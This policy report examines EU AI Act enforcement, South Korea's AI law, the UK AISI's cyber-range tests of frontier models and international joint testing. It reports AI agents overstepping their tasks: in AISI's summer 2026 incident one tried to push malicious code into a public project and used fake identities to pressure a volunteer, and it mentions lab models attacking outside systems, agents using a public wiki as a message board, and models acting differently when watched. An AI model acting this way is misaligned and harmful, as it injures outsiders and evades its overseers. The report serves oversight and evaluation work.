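Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documentation, training-data summaries and model reports that providers must prepare, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. This power requires the fewest staff because providers compile most of the material themselves.

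Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model if it cannot tell from the documents whether the provider is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Its own staff or outside experts it appoints can run the tests. The provider must give access through an API (a connection that lets software send requests to a model) or by other technical means, and the Commission can ask for source code. The article does not mention weights, or the versions without safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI. It leaves the detailed arrangements to further rules, so a company may still be able to dispute what it must provide.

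Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to meet its obligations, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so this power depends on its ability to test models. The article sets no such condition for a recall, although a court would presumably expect strong evidence for one.

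The office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it demands access or remedies. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, as it often does in competition cases.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The fixed sum is the limit only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Lawfare puts 3% at more than €9 billion. A company also risks a fine for giving incomplete or misleading answers or refusing access to a model, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

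None of the three articles guarantees access a set number of days before release, and the act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. AISI has often had access to models earlier than the AI Office could clearly demand it. American export controls could also block access.

### Mythos and the year without enforcement

Companies had to meet the act's duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely in the meantime on a panel of independent scientists, who would alert the AI Office to dangerous models. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, ten months into that year.

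In March 2026, an official said that larger providers had been hesitant to give the EU AI Office information, including a summary of training data that the AI Act already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared that spring, and AISI tested it by agreement with the company. The AI Office could talk to Anthropic, which had signed the code of practice, and could read whatever the company chose to provide. It could not demand answers, and it needed permission to test the model. European officials could study AISI's published findings but could not check them independently.

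Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission whether it had the technical capacity to enforce rules on such models. Pisonero Hernández reported Virkkunen's reply that requests for information and, "where necessary, access to models will become mandatory" in August. By then Anthropic had offered access to its models to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports DG CONNECT and its cybersecurity unit.

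Anthropic's offer to ENISA fits the argument that companies are more open with technical bodies than with regulators, since ENISA cannot fine Anthropic under the AI Act. ENISA's expertise would explain the offer equally well, because the model's main danger was hacking and ENISA could use what it learned to help defend European systems.

Testing can lag behind offers of access. KIberblick's timeline shows ENISA testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 10 September, more than a month after the Commission's powers began. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier, so ENISA was testing the previous version. It is unclear how much of what ENISA learns reaches the AI Office's safety unit.

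The delay could have caused harm, because advanced AI can produce working cyberattacks in minutes or hours, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. But the missing powers were only part of the EU's problem with Mythos, since AISI had tested the model without any legal powers. Article 92 might not have secured access either, because Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations and could have disputed whether it was on the EU market.

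### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Two days later, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Some accounts place the requests in September, possibly because some coverage came later, such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), published on 1 September.

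Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that figure refers to questions about copyright, which went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. Only some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety, and the Commission has not said how many.

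The safety questions covered:

- how a company prevents people or AI systems from stealing its models, including through physical security;
- how much access it gives outside evaluators, and what it does with their recommendations;
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

By October the Commission was also asking whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The answers about outside evaluators could be especially useful to the AI Office, because a company that has already given AISI or METR a version of its model without safeguards will find it harder to argue that the EU's testers do not need one.

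Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a further request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. This gives companies a chance to cooperate before the Commission punishes them, but it also gives a reluctant company extra time.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably received their requests later than the others. In August Virkkunen said that some providers had not needed one because the AI Office was already in close contact with them. On 11 September the Commission still would not say whether it had sent either company a formal request. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that Virkkunen had named both as recipients in an interview, along with several Chinese companies. According to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report, OpenAI and Anthropic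 had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the two requests to October.

The requests concerned the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three organisations. The Commission wanted more detail, including whether the models had affected any organisations based in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

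The Commission may struggle to win such a case, because both incidents happened during tests and the act exempts research. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised this doubt in October. A month earlier, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts were questioning how far the powers reach. Stanciuc reports that the Commission might get around the exemption by treating the escapes as evidence that the companies had failed to assess risks properly. That seems more promising than fining them for the tests themselves, but no court has ruled on it. The answer matters beyond these two companies, because Google disclosed a similar incident on 18 September.

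The act also requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", even if no regulator has asked. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, declined to say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it promptly enough. Four days later Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

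### The outside experts

The act also gives the AI Office access to outside experts, mainly through the Scientific Panel. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise the office on how to test and classify models, and the Commission can appoint individual members to carry out Article 92 evaluations.

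The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. An alert can lead the Commission to demand information, test the model or order remedies. The Commission can also respond by classifying the model as having systemic risk, which brings extra duties, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

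The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's procedure. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of members, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The panel cannot question a company directly. If a third of the panel, or 20 members, backs the request, a member leading one of its tasks can ask the Commission to question the company, but the AI Office can refuse. Only that member and the few colleagues working on the task see any answers.

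These rules protect companies from careless accusations and leaks, but they suit slow investigations better than emergencies. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides pay only for tasks the AI Office has requested. A member who spots a danger first may therefore have to gather evidence unpaid and then persuade 30 colleagues who have seen less of that evidence.

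The panel can include people whom the AI Office's citizenship rule keeps out. Up to a fifth of its members may come from outside the EU and the three neighbouring countries in its single market. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists eleven members from outside this area, including Yoshua Bengio from Canada and researchers from the United States, Britain and China. No member may have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. This prevents obvious conflicts of interest, but it also excludes the people with the most recent experience of building frontier models.

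On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It also discussed AI systems that improve themselves and whether people will still be able to monitor future models. Virkkunen described the content of the first requests there. The Commission could therefore get expert advice on the incidents while it was still collecting evidence.

The AI Office can also use contractors for the daily work of an investigation. According to the European Commission, the Office has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and one of the contracts covers tests of AI agents. Contractors can spend months building a test, which few panel members could do alongside a university job. ENISA can contribute cybersecurity expertise, but it has no comparable role in judging biological risks or manipulation.

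### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, before the EU could enforce its own rules on frontier models. Both use a computing threshold, but South Korea's is ten times as high. The Act's safety duties resemble the EU's, but its penalties are far smaller.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute that brings safety duties | More than 10²⁵ operations | At least 10²⁶ operations |
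| Main safety duties | Test the model, assess and reduce risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Identify, assess and reduce risks, set up a system for handling incidents, report the results to the science ministry |
| Who can investigate | The Commission, through the AI Office | Science ministry officials |
| Explicit right to test a model | Yes, under Article 92 | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) |

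South Korea's science ministry can demand documents and inspect a company's premises and records if it suspects a violation, and it can order the company to correct the violation. The act provides a legal basis for the country's AI safety institute but assigns it only research tasks, such as analysing risks and developing evaluation methods, so the institute cannot inspect a company on its own authority. The ministry could ask it to interpret what officials find, but the institute's researchers would see only the material the ministry had obtained.

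This keeps the institute's relations with developers separate from enforcement, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommended for such bodies. But it also leaves the country's best testers with no legal right to access models. The fine is too small to deter a large developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. If foreign companies cooperate, it will probably be to protect their reputation and their access to the Korean market.

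### Expertise or paperwork

Supporters of strong legal powers hope these powers will attract expertise, since researchers want their findings to have consequences and companies have to take a regulator seriously. Some events in the EU fit this idea. Leading researchers joined the panel, and the AI Office had filled its top scientific post by the time its powers took effect. Less than six weeks later, ENISA was testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

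But Anthropic had made its offer to ENISA before August, and the summer's incidents gave both companies other reasons to be helpful. The Commission was also paying for more posts, which attract applicants regardless of legal power. Legal power may help with recruitment, but AISI built a strong technical team without any power over developers.

Lawfare warns of the opposite result, in which companies produce documents that satisfy the law but reveal little about safety. In its safety questions since August, the AI Office has mostly asked companies to describe their own practices. Still, the office rejected the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic first supplied, and noticing what a company has left out takes some expertise.

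Written demands can also change behaviour before anyone pays a fine. The Commission began proceedings against the social network X within months of gaining powers under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. None of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Lawfare argues that platforms began to take the rules more seriously. The officials enforcing that law had more colleagues and could draw on years of competition cases. They also dealt with issues like misleading page designs, which anyone with a browser can examine.

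A frontier model's dangerous abilities are harder to check than its developer's procedures. A written reply can establish that OpenAI has a procedure for isolating its test environments, but to learn whether a model can break out of one, someone has to test it. The AI Office's small safety unit also has to read the replies, run the compliance discussions and prepare any legal case, so the first compulsory test will probably depend on contractors or panel members. ENISA could help if the test concerns hacking, but the office would have to find testers elsewhere if it concerns biological weapons.

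## How a government tests a frontier model

From 10 to 13 November 2026, AISI tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model not yet available to the public, could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company computer network, without human help. OpenAI provided the model voluntarily, so AISI did not need legal powers like those of the EU. The test took four days, but AISI had spent five months building the network and had been developing easier hacking tests since 2023.

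### Choosing the risk

AISI cannot test a new model for everything in the short time before its release. One way to choose tests is to start from the decision that a result might affect, as the French institute INESIA recommends in a paper summarised in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators should know who will use a result and which findings would change what that person does next. They can then start with quick tests and go deeper only where they find signs of a problem.

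Hacking is an easy choice by this standard. The developer has to decide how tightly to restrict a model, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, has to decide what to tell companies about it. There is also a written threshold to test against. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical", the highest level in its safety rules, if the model can do either of the following:

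- find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help;
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

In April 2026 AISI could not have told whether a model met this threshold, because all its simulated networks were poorly defended.

### Building the tasks

AISI's narrow tasks each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Some are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The full set has 96 tasks. For comparisons with older models AISI uses 70 of them, at four levels of difficulty, according to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

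| Level | Background a person would usually need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical work, but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

A real attack requires many of these skills in the right order, and failure at one stage can block everything after it. AISI tests whether a model can combine them by having it attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One early range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four connected sub-networks. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI built in the weaknesses that make it possible.

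Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has no planted weaknesses and follows many of the defensive practices that experts recommend. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

Leaving out the planted route makes a success more informative, because the model has to find an unintended way in. It also makes a failure harder to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI might not have known whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in.

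### Setting a human baseline

A score of 60% on a set of hacking tasks would mean little to a minister, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) also compares models with people. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI, explains that the institute timed experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. From these times and the models' success rates, AISI estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long an expert takes, that the model would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, AISI estimated a time horizon of 16 minutes on similar tasks.

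In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months, which implies slightly less than threefold growth in a year.

These figures depend on a few long tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few timed results for them. However, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and METR's separate results for software engineering imply a doubling every 4.2 months. The evidence for rapid growth is therefore much stronger than for any exact rate.

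AISI left cyber ranges out of its time-horizon estimates because it had only two at the time. It does estimate that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Some news coverage compared the model's fastest run on Zero Energy, which took just over five hours, with AISI's five months of work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that AISI spent those months building the network, which is a different job from breaking into it.

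### Running the model

AISI wrote its own testing software, Inspect, and released it free of charge in May 2024. A typical hacking test in Inspect has five parts:

1. A dataset contains the tasks and, where possible, the correct answers.
2. A "solver" controls how the model attempts a task. The model might choose a command, see the result and then choose the next command, until it finishes or runs out of time.
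3. A sandbox, which is an isolated computer environment, runs the commands.
4. A scorer compares the outcome with the correct answer or applies some other rule.
5. A log records what the model wrote and did, so that testers can find out why it failed.

With Inspect, testers can run the same test on another company's model without rewriting it, and a different organisation can repeat the test and check the result. METR recommends Inspect for new projects over its own older software, Vivaria. Shanghai AI Laboratory cited Inspect in its 2025 evaluation, so the software has been useful even in a country that has little formal cooperation with AISI. But a government that downloads Inspect still needs good tasks, models to test and people who can interpret the logs.

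Testers also have to choose how much work the model may do, usually by limiting the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each narrow task when it calculates time horizons. This limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do. On its early cyber ranges AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. Two governments that set different limits could therefore get quite different results for the same model.

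For Zero Energy, AISI used versions of the models without their usual safeguards against hacking, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. AISI also cut off their internet access, a precaution it had not taken in an earlier test that went wrong.

### Scoring the attempts

Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to score because the model either finds the hidden text or does not. On The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute (AISI) also counts how many of the attack's 32 steps the model completes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in the April 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times. If AISI had counted only finished attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored the same as a model that completed no steps.

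Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level narrow tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better on both early ranges.

| Model | Cyber range | Planted route | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | Yes | 3 of 10 |
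| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | Yes | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Yes | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | Yes | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | No | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | No | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra made a twelfth attempt at Zero Energy, but an unrelated technical fault cut it short. The model's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest cost about $50. At that median cost, its 12 runs would have cost roughly $2,000 in total, far less than building the range.

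Ten or twelve attempts can reveal large differences between models but not small ones. Two equally good models could easily score 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 by luck, so the improvement in Mythos Preview on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself. The 12 successes on Zero Energy are more conclusive. A model with a 78% chance of success on each attempt would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions was probably above 78%.

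GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

Some risks, such as persuasion, are harder to score because the outcome is a change in a person's mind. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, researchers from the AI Security Institute and several universities had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 models. Training and prompting affected a model's persuasiveness more than its size did, and the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A study this large takes too long to run in the weeks before a release, but its results can help testers decide what to look for. They suggest that a small model with the right training may deserve as much attention as a large one.

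### Measuring the gap to open-weight models

AISI also uses its hacking tests to estimate how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models. It finds the closed model that performs most like a new open-weight model, then counts the months between their release dates. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a gap of four months. On the cyber ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5 (November 2025), a gap of just under seven months. AISI had found gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

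The four-to-seven-month range is for the best open-weight model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. The estimate covers only hacking. The AI Security Institute warns that it cannot predict whether open-weight models will catch up as quickly after the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

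Open-weight models are also cheap to run. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retry refused requests, without a company watching for misuse.

### What the Zero Energy result means

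AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. The results are most relevant to the second condition in OpenAI's threshold, because the models devised new attacks on a well-protected network when given only a general goal. The conclusion seems reasonable, but the test differed from a real attack in several ways.

AISI gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended. The models had no login details, but according to the Thesis9 account, they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. This is the biggest reservation about the "Critical" rating, because a complete attack includes getting in from outside. AISI plans to include two separate tests in the next version of the range, one starting outside the network and the other inside.

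Zero Energy also had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders. The models' median runs lasted most of a day or longer, which might give a team time to notice and stop an attack. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search through.

Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since a model might do better with more time or better tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weak evidence that it could never break into such a network, because it might have succeeded with a larger token limit or different instructions.

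Simulated networks can therefore show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are worse at predicting how much damage it would cause. To predict damage, a government needs evidence from real systems. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a project in which the Government Cyber Coordination Centre has been exploring how departments can use frontier models safely for cyber defence.

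Tests of how a model chooses to behave are also limited because a model that suspects it is being tested may act differently in ordinary use. Monitoring models after release is not an easy substitute. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the institute's pre-release testing indicates that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

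### Reporting the findings

OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, four days after AISI finished testing. The company told *The Guardian* that it had tightened the safeguards on riskier cybersecurity requests and would vet people who wanted broader access. It is unclear how much AISI's findings contributed to these measures. OpenAI had already said it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra, so it would probably have restricted the newer model anyway.

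Inside government, AISI gives its findings on hacking to the NCSC, which turns them into advice for businesses. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), with a longer technical report. By then the model had been on sale for two weeks, so companies outside the testing arrangement had less time to prepare than OpenAI or the government. But warning them before the release would have revealed an unreleased product, and AISI might then have found it harder to get the next model.

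A testing body also has to decide how much detail to publish. Outsiders need to know the conditions of a test to judge the result, but full details could help attackers. Developers might also train a model on published tasks, deliberately or by accident, which would make its later scores meaningless. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous material and details of how they defeated safeguards. AISI's Zero Energy post roughly follows this advice, since it discloses the setup error as well as the impressive scores.

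### The incident of summer 2026

In late July 2026, AI agents that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took harmful actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside their task, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI investigated and found no evidence that anyone had been harmed, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

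Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The rate for Mythos 5 is a poor guide to how it would behave elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent. That agent also left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used, so the runs influenced one another. AISI could not tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

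AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools; they had not escaped from its systems. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the models to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need telling. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by permitted means. This mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because agents with correct instructions also went beyond the task.

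The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. Such a system might have caught the activity days earlier. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

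Similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had become public shortly before. The legal news service Out-Law noted that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the companies' new models. That explanation seems unlikely for AISI's incident, because AISI ran the test itself and blamed its own decisions in its report.

AISI disclosed the incident in August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs them. It then resumed most of its testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). So even if AISI had received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September, it could not have run the paused tests on the model for most of that month.

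A government needs secure infrastructure before it tests a model for dangerous abilities, because testers remove the model's safeguards and give it hacking tools, which can create the danger they are trying to measure. They need networks that block unexpected connections, software that monitors the agents, and staff who can stop a run immediately. A small institute may not have the money or specialist time for all this, so it might do better to begin with tests that need no internet access. Zero Energy showed that such tests can still be informative, because the Astra models succeeded offline.

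The AI Security Institute has also used frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own cloud systems, partly through a test built in Inspect. It found some, and got clearer results from the methods its staff put more effort into. Australia's government has published guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*.

### How quickly tests go out of date

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. The range had taken five months to build. On the trend AISI measured in February 2026, the time horizon of the best models slightly more than doubles in five months, and several newer models have exceeded that trend.

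The narrow tasks have the same problem. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed the six longest every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them. The tests can still show that these models are very capable, but not how far one is ahead of another.

A result can also go out of date when the developer changes the model. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, but a newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts. A government that tested only the first version would have underestimated the newer one, which had the same name. Repeating old tests on each new version takes little work once the software exists, but testers can do so only if the developer tells them about the change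 and gives them access.

AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges and to test other companies' models on Zero Energy. Its older tests will remain useful for open-weight models, which are further from passing them all. A government without early access to closed models could start with tests like these.

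## Sharing tests and expertise between governments

AISI put far more effort into building the Zero Energy test than into running it, so a government that can borrow a finished test avoids most of the work. A country with few experts can also use other governments' published results, and sometimes get staff, money or computing power from them. It is much less likely to get access to unreleased models, because companies decide who may use them.

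### The International Network

Much of this sharing happens through the International Network. Its founding document set no specific goals, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a 2024 paper from an American think tank. The document suggested that members might coordinate research, share resources, and exchange or jointly develop evaluations. Germany and Italy signed it in May 2024 but did not become members in their own right. Kenya became the last member that September, joining Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

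The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. At their San Diego meeting in December 2025, they changed the group's name, made Britain its coordinator and narrowed its focus to the science of measuring and evaluating AI, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The narrower focus avoids questions on which members disagree, such as how strictly to regulate developers, and probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

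The American role has shrunk in some ways. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the group, and the United States hosted its first meeting and helped lead its first joint test. It only commented on the hacking results of the second test and took no part in the third. But American methods remain influential. Testers in the third exercise used the US centre's code for one set of hacking tasks. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* also publicised the practices members had agreed on, which AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out in February 2026.

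The group completed its first full guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in time for a meeting in Seoul that July. It builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, and gives new testers practical advice on choosing, running and debugging existing tests that software can grade. It does not cover building tests, interpreting results, attacking a model's safeguards or evaluating agents. A team following it could competently run a standard set of exam questions but would need other help with something like Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute says the members' next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

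### The joint testing exercises

The International Network has published three joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did, based on the test reports.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), Britain (hacking) | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), Britain (hacking) |
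| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Six main models, identified only by letters |
| Languages | 14 in one of the tests | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | Three existing benchmarks | Responding to harmful requests; hacking | Acting as an agent without leaking data or committing fraud; hacking |

The November 2024 exercise was a trial. The United States ran the 14-language test, in which the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The published report says other members contributed but does not name them.

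Singapore led the language tests in February 2025, with Japan as co-lead. Japan translated the questions, and Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its own testing software. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) has separate chapters on nine of the languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Malay and Telugu.

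The testers used more than 6,000 translated prompts. An AI model scored the answers, and people checked its scores. The human and AI scores differed more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, so automatic scoring can be unreliable even in a language with plenty of written material.

The July 2025 exercise gave agents simulated tools and 156 tasks in each language (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless requests with a trap, such as posting several tweets from a file when one contained a password.

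Averaged across languages, a large closed model passed about 46% of the tasks and a smaller open-weight model about 23%. These scores make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail by being unable to use its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed this way. Each single-language score also came from one run, so a score of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Many of the smaller differences between languages could be due to chance.

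The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a leader of this exercise too. But Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and Britain as leaders of its two parts. They describe Japan as one of three countries that checked Singapore's English results. The reports therefore confirm that Singapore led the language work in both 2025 exercises, and that Japan shared the lead in February.

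### Making results comparable

The hacking part of the July exercise gives the best evidence on why two governments might get different results from the same model. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models, E and F, on Cybench's 40 professional-level challenges and 79 easier Intercode tasks. They agreed on standard conditions of ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same tools, then changed one condition at a time.

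The choice of tasks affected the scores most. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, lowered Model E's scores but not Model F's. Seah and colleagues suggest that other settings had already limited Model F's randomness. If so, two testers could report the same temperature and still be running quite different tests.

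Results also depended heavily on chance. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but failed them on others, so a government that tried each task once could easily have misjudged which ones the model could do. Trying each task five times reduced the uncertainty, but ten attempts reduced it only slightly more.

The result on token limits did not hold for a newer model. In 2025 both models got almost all their successes from their first million tokens, and doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped Model E. Less than a year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. A government that had made the 2025 finding a permanent rule would have badly underestimated the newer model.

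Scoring was the weak point in the work on leaks and fraud. Two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili and were usually too lenient. For example, one judge might pass an agent that started a criminal task and then paused to ask a question, while a human reviewer would fail it.

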